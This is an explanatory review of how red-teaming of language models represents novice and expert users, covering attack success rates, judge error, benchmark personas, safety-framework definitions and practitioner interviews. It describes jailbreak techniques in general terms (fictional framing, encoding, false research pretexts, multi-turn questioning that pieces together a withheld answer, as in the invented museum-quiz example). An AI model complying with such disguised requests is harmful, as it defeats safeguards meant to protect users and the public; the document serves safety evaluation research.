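# Simulating novice and expert users when red-teaming language models

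## What it means for a test prompt to stand for a novice or an expert

Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it behave in ways its makers forbid. By the 1960s, the US military was using the term "red team" for groups that modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union, and computer security has its own version of the practice. To red-team a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, a tester usually writes a request that the model should refuse and checks the response. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined six exercises, most of them run by AI companies, along with the research literature, and found no consensus on the scope of red-teaming, its structure or the criteria for assessing it.

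When a company employee tests a chatbot by asking for something forbidden, the prompt represents one that somebody else might send. That person may ask plainly, know a few tricks, or be a practised specialist, and the test result depends a good deal on which of these users the tester had in mind.

### The parts of a test

A safeguard is anything meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and many also filter the models' inputs and outputs. The target model is the one whose safeguards are being tested. Testing starts from a seed query, the original request from which testers make variants. Testers can send it unchanged or revise it over several tries, using each reply to improve the next attempt. Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, distinguish this repeated revision from attacks that unfold over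 a conversation, in which innocent-looking early turns lead to harm.

A judge then decides whether each response is unsafe. The judge may be a person, a list of keywords, a trained classifier or another language model. From the judge's verdicts comes the number that most studies report, the attack success rate:

attack success rate = attempts that draw a response judged unsafe ÷ all attempts

If 12 attempts out of 40 succeed, the rate is 30 per cent. The arithmetic is trivial, but the interpretation is harder. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, compare the figure to a survival rate in a medical trial, which means something only for a given population of patients, followed for a given time. An attack success rate likewise estimates something about a population of attacks, made under certain conditions, and the imagined user is part of those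 conditions. (So is the counting rule: a study that gives each seed query many tries and counts one success as enough will report a higher rate.)

Two other things can spoil the number. The seed queries may not ask for anything forbidden. One well-known set of 160 "harmful" prompts includes a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work, and a model that answers it has not failed at anything. The judge may also be wrong, and wrong by different amounts in different places. If α is the true rate of success, the rate a study should expect to observe is

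(share of real successes the judge catches) × α + (share of safe responses it wrongly flags) × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both fail half the time, scored by a judge that is 80 per cent accurate on each. The judge overcounts failures for one system and undercounts them for the other, so the expected measured failure rates are 60 and 46 per cent.

### Why the imagined user matters

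A safeguard that stops every plain request may still fail against someone skilled. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute described two tests, six months apart, of systems that refuse questions about biological misuse. In both, its specialists found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards across a range of forbidden requests. They broke the earlier system in ten minutes with a publicly known technique, but needed more than seven hours and a new technique to break the later one. The Institute expected a novice to need far longer to develop something similar. A test of only plain requests could not have measured that gap or shown that either system could be broken.

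More recent figures support this. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks against four leading models and assumed a low-effort attacker for its headline results. For some of the models, real jailbreaking expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

Testing only with experts has the opposite weakness, since experts look for difficult failures and may miss easy ones. The AI Security Institute noticed that some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. Researchers have made this point most strongly about bias. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) cites earlier work in which everyday users raised harms that formal audits had overlooked. *Exposing AI Bias by Crowdsourcing* (Guo, Venkit and colleagues, 2025) analysed a university competition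 from late 2023 in which 52 people submitted 75 prompts meant to draw biased output. One entrant asked for ten love stories and found no gay couple in any of them. The researchers retested 66 of the prompts and reproduced the bias in 53.

That is decent evidence that ordinary requests expose ordinary failures, but weaker evidence that experts would have missed them. A prompt counted as reproduced if it crossed a modest threshold on any one of nine models. The nine entrants interviewed included students of computer science and cybersecurity. The "expert" methods in the comparison came from published papers, and no group of experts did the same task.

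Feffer and colleagues found that crowdworkers with limited time tended to stick to the kinds of harm that were easy to produce, so risks that take more work to reach could go untested.

### Two kinds of skill

"Novice" and "expert" can describe a person's position on at least two scales. Domain expertise is knowledge of the subject asked about, such as chemistry or banking. Adversarial skill is knowledge of how safeguards work and how they fail. "Sophistication" is the general word for the combination, but it is often too general to be useful, because a person can have plenty of one and none of the other.

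| | Low adversarial skill | High adversarial skill |
|---|---|---|
| **Low domain expertise** | Asks openly, in everyday words | Disguises or reframes the request, but in everyday words, and may not notice a wrong answer |
| **High domain expertise** | Asks openly, in precise technical terms, and can check the answer | Disguises or reframes a precise technical request, and can check the answer |

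Naive queries belong in the left-hand column. They are prompts that ask openly for forbidden content, without disguising or justifying the request. A naive query can still show deep knowledge of its subject. An expert probe is a prompt or conversation by someone with high domain expertise, high adversarial skill or both, so the term means little unless the writer specifies which.

Studies tend to record either a user's skill at jailbreaking or their experience in the dangerous field, but not both. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which tested filters on a model's inputs and outputs, applicants rated their own jailbreaking experience as new, part-time or hobbyist, or full-time bug bounty hunter. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), which sets out how a developer might argue that its safeguards are good enough, defines a novice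 as someone with little or no experience in the dangerous field and less than $30,000 to spend. However, the testers it would use to represent this novice are contractors chosen for their skill at evading safeguards.

The use of contractors skilled at breaking safeguards to stand in for novices is deliberate. The reasoning is that if they can't break the safeguards in a given time, novices won't either. This seems a sound way to set an upper limit on what novices can extract, provided the contractors try the plain request before anything clever, because a filter tuned to catch known tricks might let the plain request through. It doesn't describe how novices behave, so a designer who wants to know what most users will run into needs a different method.

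Skill also changes during a test. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) followed people who probed chatbots for stereotypes about their own group, including those attached to South Korea's provincial universities. They knew the subject from experience, but most stalled at first. After a first success, and with a card of suggested strategies, they quickly developed sophisticated attacks, so a label of "low adversarial skill" given at the start would have been wrong by the end.

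A prompt may show far more adversarial skill than its sender has, because the sender can reuse other people's work. Some of the attacks that worked in FAR.AI's tests used parts from public forums and code repositories, which a person could find in about fifteen minutes of searching. The text alone will not always show whether the skill is the sender's own.

### Intent, persistence and resources

Intent, meaning what the user wants, is one of three other properties that get confused with skill. A malicious user wants to do harm, a vulnerable user may be endangered by the answer, and a curious user wants to see what happens. These differences don't determine how skilled the user is. A person in distress who asks a chatbot about dangerous doses may be a pharmacist or may know nothing about medicine, and many of the most skilled jailbreakers do it for fun or for pay.

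Persistence is how long someone keeps going. Clymer and colleagues plot how many forbidden requests a tester gets answered as the hours pass, and separately estimate how much time novices would be willing to put in. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) instead gives the hired team advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences, to compensate for the much greater effort a real attacker might put in. How much extra information makes up for a given amount of missing time is a guess.

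Resources are money, equipment, access and helpers. FAR.AI measures the strength of safeguards in dollars. It spent $58 to find an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every field tested. It found no such attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that one would cost more than $14,000. The money pays for automated search, and the toolkit that FAR.AI built supplies the skill.

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, separates six such attributes, all of which describe capacity rather than intent. Two of them, prior domain knowledge and technical sophistication with AI, come close to the distinction above. The second is broader than adversarial skill, since someone who can run a model on their own hardware may never have tried to get round a refusal. Zhang describes two example users. One is a radicalised microbiologist who works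 alone, has months available but little money, and has barely used AI beyond consumer chatbots. The other is a gang of five criminals with funds and some fluency in AI, who know little about their target and want a quick return. Calling both "moderately capable" would hide that the microbiologist needs help with planning while the gang needs knowledge. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) advises developers to state which threat actors a safeguard must stop, and under what assumptions.

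### A museum quiz in four cells

Suppose a maritime museum installs a chatbot that talks about the exhibits and runs a quiz. The museum has instructed it never to reveal the quiz answers. The answer to question 7 is the backstaff, an instrument that sailors used to measure the height of the sun while facing away from it. The seed query is a request for that answer, and the judge is a staff member who marks a response unsafe if it would let a visitor answer the question.

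A child who knows little about either navigational instruments or how chatbots fail asks for the answer to question 7. A retired ship's officer, who has never thought about how chatbots fail, knows that only two or three instruments are possible and asks whether it was the backstaff. The chatbot, which readily discusses the exhibits, confirms it. Her knowledge of instruments gets her the answer without any need to disguise the request. A student who has read about chatbots but knows little about instruments invents an official reason for needing the answer. A curator who understands both subjects asks a series of harmless-looking questions about materials and dates over a long conversation, so that the replies reveal the answer only when combined.

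The counts below are invented. Each kind of visitor makes 50 attempts on each of two versions of the chatbot.

| Visitor | Leaks, version A | Rate, A | Leaks, version B | Rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither skill (child) | 1 of 50 | 2% | 14 of 50 | 28% |
| Domain expertise only (officer) | 6 of 50 | 12% | 16 of 50 | 32% |
| Adversarial skill only (student) | 18 of 50 | 36% | 15 of 50 | 30% |
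| Both (curator) | 35 of 50 | 70% | 15 of 50 | 30% |
| All visitors | 60 of 200 | 30% | 60 of 200 | 30% |

Version A reveals its secrets to curators but not to children, while Version B reveals them to everyone at about the same rate. The two versions have the same average, so a designer who saw only the bottom row would have no reason to prefer either.

The average also depends on the mix of visitors the tester chose. If 90 per cent of real visitors have neither skill, 6 per cent know the subject, 3 per cent know the tricks and 1 per cent know both, the rate for version A falls to 4.3 per cent (0.90 × 2 + 0.06 × 12 + 0.03 × 36 + 0.01 × 70), while version B stays at 28.3. For a quiz, the weighted rate is probably the one that matters. Where a single success could do grave harm, it is the wrong measure, because visitors with both skills succeed 70 per cent of the time but add only 0.7 percentage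 points to it.

Splitting the results makes each estimate less certain. At the usual 95 per cent confidence, one leak in 50 attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from nearly zero to about 11 per cent, so the gap between the child and the officer could be due to chance. Splitting also makes the judge's accuracy matter more. If a keyword filter that looks for the word "backstaff" replaced the member of staff, it would miss many of the curator's roundabout leaks. If it caught 60 per cent of her leaks and flagged nothing wrongly, her measured leak rate would fall from 70 per cent to 42 per cent, and version A would look safer against experts than it is.

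An average can also stay steady in real data while the results for individual prompts change. Chouldechova and colleagues put 100 prompts to two Llama 2 models while raising the temperature, which makes replies more random. The average success rate for a single try stayed near 20 per cent over most of the range, but many prompts became less likely to succeed and others rose from almost no chance of success to a small one.

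### What different kinds of evidence can answer

Benchmarks and company safety frameworks define types of users, such as the naive and knowledgeable users in the AILuminate benchmark. These definitions can show whom the designers had in mind, but not whether real users resemble them. Interviews with red-teamers can show how practitioners picture a user when there is no written definition. The best evidence on whether skill changes the outcome is an experiment that gives novices and experts the same task, as long as the groups don't also differ in pay, time or motive. Collections of prompts from crowds, competitions and hired specialists record what people typed under the incentives they had.

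Language models can also play the user. A researcher gives the model a persona, a written description of an imagined user, and checks whether the prompts it writes change. Finding out whether they change in the way real people's prompts differ requires prompts from real people. Researchers can also rewrite a seed query, changing its wording, framing or technical content while keeping what it asks for, which can isolate the effect of the prompt from that of the person. Attacker strength can be measured without the labels "novice" and "expert", by counting the hours, dollars or attempts needed to get past a model's safeguards.

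## How benchmarks and safety frameworks define their users

A benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts with rules for scoring the responses. Its writers have to decide whose prompts to imitate, and MLCommons, a nonprofit that benchmarks AI systems, has published its decisions.

MLCommons designed version 0.5 of its AI Safety Benchmark around an adult chatting in English with a general-purpose assistant, and distinguished three types of user: typical, malicious and vulnerable. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Mattson, 2024) reports 43,090 test items, all made with templates, and warns against using this early version to judge whether a system is safe.

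None of the three labels describes skill, so a teenager typing the first thing that comes to mind and a career fraudster who has spent months learning what chatbots refuse would both count as malicious users. Even if the labels did describe skill, templates would have removed most differences in how such people write, because they put different content into the same sentence.

### Naive and knowledgeable users

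*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes AILuminate 1.0, the successor to that draft, and divides users by skill instead. Naive users are malicious or vulnerable people who ask for hazardous content straightforwardly. Knowledgeable users are also malicious or vulnerable, but have a basic understanding of AI safety and may, for example, give a misleading context, such as a claim to be a safety researcher. There is no longer a category for typical users, and a person in distress is in the same category as a fraudster if both ask plainly.

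The two personas differ in adversarial skill, but both fall in the lower part of the range. Ghosh and colleagues say that neither represents an expert who uses complex techniques and adapts them to the model's replies, a user they planned to add later. The test format also rules out that user, since each test consists of one prompt and one response. Neither definition includes domain expertise, so a chemist and a schoolchild asking about chemistry could both be naive users.

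The benchmark covers 12 hazard categories, from violent crime to unqualified financial advice. Its 24,000 English prompts are split into two equal sets, each with 1,000 prompts per category. Developers can practise on one set, while MLCommons keeps the other confidential for official grading so that nobody can tune a model to it. Three main suppliers, chosen from more than 25 candidates, wrote roughly equal shares of the prompts. They had to spread their prompts evenly over hazards and personas, or about 500 prompts per persona in each category of each set. They also had to record each prompt's persona and whether a language model had generated or translated any part of the prompt. The personas were therefore instructions to writers, some of whom may have used a language model to write the prompts.

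An even split makes sense for comparing the two personas, because it measures both equally well. It is a strange basis for a single overall grade, though, unless half of all hazardous requests really come from knowledgeable users. MLCommons grades a system by its share of violating responses relative to a reference system. A share between half and one and a half times the reference earns "Good", and anything from there up to three times earns "Fair". As with the museum's visitors, the result depends on the mix of users, and in this invented case the mix changes the grade:

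| | Naive prompts | Knowledgeable prompts | Even split | 95% naive, 5% knowledgeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference system | 2% | 6% | 4% | 2.2% |
| Tested system | 1% | 13% | 7% | 1.6% |
| Tested ÷ reference | 0.5 | 2.2 | 1.75 (Fair) | 0.73 (Good) |

The two personas don't face quite the same test, because the scoring guidance allows annotators to accept generic, high-level information unless the user shows malicious intent. A bland answer can therefore count as a violation when a naive user states a bad purpose, but might pass when a knowledgeable user hides it. The effect is probably small, since the rule can't excuse an answer that goes beyond common knowledge.

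### How MLCommons checked the prompts

Fifteen volunteers each checked 30 to 50 prompts for realism, across four languages. That makes at most 750 checks, while the English sets alone contain 24,000 prompts. Ghosh and colleagues report that all suppliers generally passed. The check could catch prompts that no person would plausibly type, but the volunteers could only guess what a malicious stranger would write. Ghosh and colleagues also name semantic diversity, external validity and coverage of the hazards as criteria, but not whether a prompt fits its persona.

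They also compared the lengths of their prompts with those in a million conversations from a public site for trying out chatbots and in WildGuardMix, a mostly synthetic dataset. This is a weak test of realism. Most people on a public chatbot site aren't asking for anything forbidden, so their messages are a poor guide to the length of a malicious request. The comparison also leaves out unusually long and short prompts from both outside collections, and elaborate jailbreaks would probably be among the long ones. Even if the lengths matched perfectly, the wording could still be unrealistic.

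MLCommons acknowledges on its methods page that its main suppliers relied on machine translation and a lay understanding of Indian culture for their Hindi prompts. To fill this gap, it commissioned Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian organisation, to write 1,000 prompts in each of two categories, hate and sex-related crimes, with the help of social workers, journalists, psychologists and researchers. In another side project, the French company PRISM Eval generated prompts optimised against the models under test, which comes closer to the adaptive expert missing from the benchmark. Neither of the benchmark's personas includes the domain expertise or stronger adversarial skill used in these projects.

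### What the jailbreak benchmark adds

In October 2025 Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing v0.5 of the Jailbreak Benchmark from MLCommons*, added an attacker who knows the publicly shared tricks. They took 1,200 AILuminate prompts, sent each one unaltered, then sent it again in versions transformed by known jailbreak techniques. Some techniques wrap a request in a fictional scenario and others encode or translate it. The main result is a subtraction:

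resilience gap = share of safe responses to the original prompts − share of safe responses to the transformed prompts

Across 39 anonymised open-weight text models, the share of safe responses fell from 79.89 per cent without an attack to 60.07 per cent under attack. On the results page for MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, 35 of the 39 models have a lower grade under attack than without it, and none is graded above "Good" under attack. The drop was similar in 11 of the 12 hazard categories, all except sexual content, where the models had done worst without an attack.

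The gap is an imperfect measure of the difference between a naive user and a skilled one. Goel and colleagues call the first score "naïve safety" and describe it as behaviour with a non-adversarial user. But they drew the 1,200 prompts from AILuminate's practice set, which contains both personas, so some of the "naive" baseline presumably came from the knowledgeable one. They also reworded the personas as "unsophisticated" and "explicit, technically aware". The second phrase could describe someone who knows chemistry or someone who knows how to jailbreak a model.

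The benchmark also implies an odd attacker, because it gives every technique equal weight. Two techniques had a large effect and the weakest had almost none, though all but one cut at least one model's safe share by more than 30 points. Equal weighting describes someone who works through a list of techniques, tries each once on every request and never notices which ones work. A real person with modest skill would probably settle on the technique that worked, and would do better than the average. For a related reason, Goel and colleagues decline to treat the score as a measure of risk, since an attacker needs to succeed only once.

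The judge may also have inflated the gap. It was a single language model, which the researchers tested on 921 items with known answers after applying the attack techniques to them. It passed 17.1 per cent of unsafe responses as safe and wrongly flagged 29.7 per cent of safe ones. If those error rates held in the benchmark itself, the 39.9 per cent of responses that the judge called unsafe under attack would correspond to a true rate of about 19 per cent:

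(0.399 − 0.297) ÷ (0.829 − 0.297) ≈ 0.19

The same correction gives an impossible result for the original prompts. The judge called only 20.1 per cent of all responses to them unsafe, which couldn't happen if it wrongly flagged 29.7 per cent of the safe ones, so it must wrongly flag a smaller share on these prompts. Some of the 20-point gap therefore probably comes from the judge getting worse under attack rather than from the models. How much is hard to say, because the 921 items may not resemble the benchmark's own mix of responses.

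The next version, 0.7, contains no new scores. MLCommons (2026) stressed in its February 2026 announcement that this was not a benchmark release, and in mid-2026 its page for the whole family of benchmarks still listed version 0.5. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* that nobody had yet analysed the judge's reliability for each type of attack, and that without that analysis the results could not support strong claims about robustness.

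Version 0.7 sorts attacks by how they work, and its only user is an outsider with no special access who sends a single prompt. Maple and colleagues exclude conversations over several turns and prompts that mix techniques without one dominating, because they reasonably want any two annotators to put a given prompt in the same category. But a practised attacker would probably mix techniques and adjust to replies, so making the categories cleaner also makes them cover less of what an expert does.

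### Novices in safety frameworks

AI companies define users for a different purpose, to specify which model capabilities would call for stronger protection. Their safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle catastrophic risks, often describe these capabilities in terms of whom a model could help. OpenAI and Anthropic have both described people with more technical training than a typical member of the public. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI used "novice" for anyone with a basic relevant technical background. In the 2025 versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic wrote of people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering.

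To set such a threshold, a company must define how much help is too much as well as who is being helped. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and found that they defined this limit poorly. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, likewise left the choice of baselines open in its *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025).

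The most concrete description of a novice is in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard that lists 28 things a developer should disclose about tests of a model's chemical and biological capabilities. To get even partial credit on the first, the developer must say which threat the test concerns, including the type of actor. The standard's example answer describes a small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

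This description helps developers choose the test. McCaslin and colleagues' imaginary developer assumes that specialised laboratory technique is a major barrier for such people, concludes that accessible PhD-level advice would be worrying, and so tests the model on laboratory troubleshooting. In the same set of examples, science undergraduates score 60 per cent on a test of this kind, and a lower score from a model would be strong evidence that it lacks the capability. Novices therefore also provide a baseline for judging the model. The standard requires developers to describe the people behind any human baseline and how they recruited them, so a reader can check whether those people fit the description. However, it covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could earn full marks for a complete description of a badly chosen novice.

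"At most an undergraduate degree" covers a biology graduate with three years of laboratory classes, a software engineer and somebody who left school at sixteen. The budget is also a choice, and Clymer and colleagues allowed their novice twice as much.

These definitions specify different things about a person:

| Definition | Intent | Domain expertise | Adversarial skill | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
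| MLCommons v0.5: typical, malicious, vulnerable | Stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| AILuminate: naive | Malicious or vulnerable | Not stated | None: asks plainly | Not stated |
| AILuminate: knowledgeable | Malicious or vulnerable | Not stated | Basic | Not stated |
| STREAM's example novice | Malicious | At most a first degree in a technical subject | Not stated | About $15,000 |

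A software engineer who has spent years jailbreaking chatbots but knows no biology counts as a novice under STREAM's example, yet is more skilled at attacking models than either AILuminate persona. A biosecurity team would not consider a retired biochemist who has never heard of jailbreaking a novice, but MLCommons would class the same person as naive. A developer's report that its model is "safe with novices" under one definition would therefore be very little evidence that it is safe with novices under the other.

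The gap in STREAM is mostly deliberate. STREAM is meant for tests of what a model can do, and it says that it is not sufficient for red-teaming. The gap becomes a problem when someone reuses a capability test's definition of a novice in a test of safeguards without adding what STREAM leaves out.

### Graded scales from computer security

People who certify the security of products such as smart cards have long used finer distinctions than novice and expert. The Common Criteria is an international standard for such certification. Under version 3.1 of its evaluation manual, the Common Methodology, evaluators rate an attack on five factors that reflect what is needed to find it and carry it out, then add up the points to get its "attack potential". A total of 0 to 9 is "Basic", 10 to 13 "Enhanced-Basic", 14 to 19 "Moderate", 20 to 24 "High", and anything more "Beyond High". The evaluators then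 check whether the product withstands attacks up to the level its certificate requires.

Suppose a student wants the maritime museum's chatbot to reveal its quiz answers. He knows roughly how chatbots fail, uses published material and an ordinary laptop, and succeeds after ten days. The last column shows the same student if he had once worked at the museum and seen the chatbot's confidential instructions.

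| Factor | Points available | Student | Student with inside knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) | 2 | 2 |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (several kinds of expert) | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 (public) to 11 (critical secrets) | 0 | 7 |
| Access to the target | 0 (unlimited) to 10 (difficult) | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several custom-built items) | 0 | 0 |
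| **Total** | | **5 (Basic)** | **12 (Enhanced-Basic)** |

The student moves up a level without becoming any more skilled. Needing more time can also raise the score. A layman who needs four months scores 13 for time alone, while an expert who needs only a day scores 6 in all. The total is reasonable for a certifier, who wants to know how demanding an attack is. The five separate ratings are much more useful to someone who has to write a user's prompts, since the layman and the expert would write very different ones.

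Two further problems arise with language models. Anyone can usually reach a public chatbot with an ordinary computer, so access and equipment will often score zero, leaving the other three factors to determine the total. There is also no row for domain expertise. Someone trying to break a smart card needs to know how cards work, but someone who gets past a chatbot's safeguards wants an answer about another subject. The museum's curator knows about navigational instruments as well as chatbots, but if she knew as much about chatbots as the student does, she would get the same three points for expertise.

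STIX, a standard format for sharing information about cyber attacks, has separate vocabularies for an attacker's sophistication, resources and motivation. Version 2.1 has seven levels of sophistication: none, minimal, intermediate, advanced, expert, innovator and strategic. Attackers at the lower levels run tools that others made, sometimes without understanding them. At higher levels, they build their own tools from known weaknesses and then discover new ones. The top level includes states that plant weaknesses in products during manufacture. The resources vocabulary ranges from an individual to a government.

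On the STIX scale, the student would probably count as "minimal" if he only copied published jailbreaks, and as "intermediate" if he could choose and combine them well. AILuminate's naive and knowledgeable users would sit at about "none" and "minimal". This mapping is loose because the STIX levels describe hacking into computers, but it gives some idea of how much of the range lies above the two personas.

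AI companies have begun to build their own scales, which rate jailbreaks rather than people. When Anthropic redeployed its Claude Fable 5 model in 2026, it published an early draft of a severity scale it had worked on with partners in its software-security programme. According to SecurityBrief UK, the scale adds up four scores: how much a jailbreak gives attackers beyond what public sources offer, how many different tasks it works for, how much skill or effort it takes to turn into a practical attack, and how easily others could discover it. In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed a similar rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) likened it to the scale security teams use to rank software flaws.

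This scale accounts for the user's skill as a property of the technique. That suits cases where an expert finds a jailbreak once and posts it for everyone else. It also separates the skill needed to discover a technique from the skill needed to use it, which a persona tends to merge.

### What a written definition can show

A written definition of the user is useful because it makes clear what a test covers. Nobody outside MLCommons can read its confidential prompts, but anyone can tell from its definitions that a good AILuminate grade is not evidence of how a system responds to an expert who adapts. If two laboratories each tested "ordinary users" without defining the phrase, they could disagree only because they meant different people by it.

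A researcher could check fairly easily whether the prompts match the definition by removing the labels from a few hundred AILuminate prompts and asking readers to sort them into naive and knowledgeable. If the readers did no better than chance, that would show that the suppliers had written the same kind of prompt for both personas. Maple and colleagues already require independent annotators to agree on which technique a prompt uses, and the same requirement would make sense for personas.

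Even if every prompt is sorted correctly, the personas could fail to match real users. The naive persona is based on the assumption that unskilled users ask straightforwardly. Some surely do, but others may paste in published jailbreak material like that found by FAR.AI. If that is common, the naive half of the benchmark makes systems look safer with unskilled users than they are. Revealing this error would take prompts from real people, including novices recruited for trials, rather than more careful wording of the persona. It would also help to know whether practitioners consult such definitions when they write prompts.

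## What red-team practitioners say about the users they imagine

Interviews with people who write test prompts suggest that many have no particular user in mind. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, spoke to 22 people who make or reuse red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts for drawing unsafe responses out of a model. They found 107 suitable people through two public repositories and invited 76. Fifteen of the 22 who accepted were PhD students, and all had a background in computer science. Only 3 of the 16 industry practitioners they invited took part, compared with 19 of the other 60. The study is therefore mostly about how academics build public datasets. Its findings matter because other researchers reuse those datasets, but they are weak evidence about how a company tests its own chatbot.

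### Searching for prompts that work

Twenty of the 22 treated red-teaming as a search. Nobody can try every possible prompt, so they looked for efficient ways to find the ones that succeed. They measured progress by attack success rate, how much of the space of prompts they had covered, and how varied their prompts were. The other two saw the task as detecting bad output, such as hate speech or self-contradiction.

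Alvarado Garcia and colleagues trace the search view to training in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, and the detection view to training in language processing. But only four participants gave their background as machine learning or reinforcement learning, while fourteen described expertise in language models or language processing, which doesn't fit this explanation well. It seems at least as likely that people search for successful attacks because their field rewards high success rates.

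A search like this doesn't require an imagined user. If the model responds unsafely, a string of text that no person would ever type counts as much as a teenager's question. Nineteen of the 22 also worked only with single prompts, which excludes the expert who adapts to replies, as does AILuminate's format.

Many participants adopted someone else's definition of harm. Ten reused existing datasets and their categories. One of these ten favoured prompts about illegal activities over prompts about fake celebrity news, which seemed less serious. Participants who wrote their own datasets had more freedom, but relied on their own sense of what was plausible. One team collecting prompts about social stigmas kept those that seemed reasonable to its members and to people living in the United States.

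Testers who reuse a dataset inherit its wording as well as its categories. One participant complained that BeaverTails, a popular dataset that labels more than 100 harmful actions, mostly rephrased the same ones. If the original writers all asked in the same style, every later test built on their prompts has the same imagined user, whether or not anyone chose that user.

### Context, interaction and the specific user

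Alvarado Garcia and colleagues conclude that practitioners overlook the context of use, the type of interaction and the specific user. Context can change whether a response counts as harmful. One participant couldn't decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law in his home country differed from the law where he worked. To show that the type of interaction matters, the researchers cite an experiment in which some models were 71 per cent more vulnerable after a five-turn conversation in English. They also report that participants assessed risk for a generic population and rarely asked who would be harmed.

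This is convincing for the people interviewed, but how they were recruited partly explains it. A general-purpose dataset isn't made for a particular product or audience, so its author has little reason to think about either. One participant did start from the application, and said the right dataset would depend on whether the system was, for example, an insurance company's customer agent.

The "specific user" here is also mainly the person at risk, such as a child or an older adult. That may be the person typing, as when a teenager in distress asks for advice, but a fraudster's victim never sees the chatbot. None of the themes in the analysis concerns the skill of the person typing. In *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) had earlier asked people who attack language models about their own motives, goals and techniques, whereas test designers describe somebody else.

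Skill does matter when participants judge responses. One pointed out that a model may answer a dangerous question with inaccurate or fictional instructions, and participants were unsure whether to count that as a success. That should depend on the user's domain expertise. Another participant said that only professionals could judge the accuracy of some answers about chemistry. Yet none of the 22 participants had red-teamed with experts from outside computer science. Eight had people check at least some of the output, but most participants reported no specific criteria for choosing the checkers.

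All of these accounts are self-reported. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues chose interviews because companies keep red-teaming confidential, academics usually do the same until they publish, and watching people work doesn't reveal their reasons. To discourage idealised accounts, they based their questions on each participant's published work. This helps with checkable facts, such as whether a dataset contains conversations, but it can't show whether a participant pictured a user while writing a prompt and later forgot, or thought of one only when the interviewer asked.

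### What practitioners write when asked for a persona

In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) recruited 11 people from industry who evaluate and red-team generative AI, and watched them use the PersonaTeaming Playground. This tool grew out of the team's automated experiments with personas. The tester describes a persona in free text, and a language model rewrites seed queries to suit it.

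Each participant thought aloud during three sessions. In the first, about ten minutes long, they rewrote three seed queries by hand. In the second, of similar length, they picked from lists of risk categories and attack styles, and the software rewrote the queries to match. In the third, about half an hour long, they wrote personas and could edit both the personas and the resulting prompts. A short interview followed.

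Ten of the 11 participants wrote a persona of themselves. All ten included hobbies, such as cooking, hiking or video games, and many added where they grew up, their profession or their cultural community. One persona was a developer working on AI safety who liked rock climbing. Participants felt these details represented them authentically, and one said the details made a persona easier to reason about.

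When practitioners wrote about their personas in the third person, they tended to describe expertise and skills. One invented a spy called Jake, who knew three languages and had posed as an English teacher in Moscow. Two others listed manipulation techniques that their personas could use.

Participants were also more reluctant to escalate towards harmful content when writing as themselves. One said that writing in the third person felt more like an experiment, while writing in the first person "felt too close and I kept pulling back". The only participant who never wrote a first-person persona preferred a fictional character.

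A test set made this way would contain many AI professionals with pleasant hobbies and a number of experts who resemble thriller characters. It would probably have few malicious people with no special skills, although safety frameworks and AILuminate's naive persona both cover such people. Personas that practitioners base on themselves aren't good substitutes for ordinary users either. A developer who works on AI safety knows what tends to trigger a refusal and may avoid it without meaning to.

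The reluctance could also distort comparisons between the two groups. Suppose the maritime museum's chatbot gives away a single quiz answer on 30 per cent of tries and the whole answer sheet on 5 per cent, regardless of who asks. If the first-person personas ask only for one answer and the third-person experts ask for the sheet, ordinary visitors will look six times as successful as experts. To avoid this, a designer would have to give both groups the same seed queries and check that the rewritten versions still ask for the same thing.

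One participant noticed that most of the generated prompts sounded like outsiders describing a group rather than like its members speaking. Deng and colleagues recommend describing a persona's circumstances, such as working nights or caring for a parent, instead of the supposed traits of a group. When the stakes are high, they want someone from the relevant community to review the persona or help write it. The advice is sensible, but they haven't tested whether it makes prompts more realistic.

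Participants liked the tool. All were surprised by prompts generated from their own personas, and they found these more natural than category-based prompts. But the study can't separate the effect of personas from the effect of practice, because everyone did the sessions in the same order and had already practised for about twenty minutes before writing a persona. The persona session was also three times as long as either of the others.

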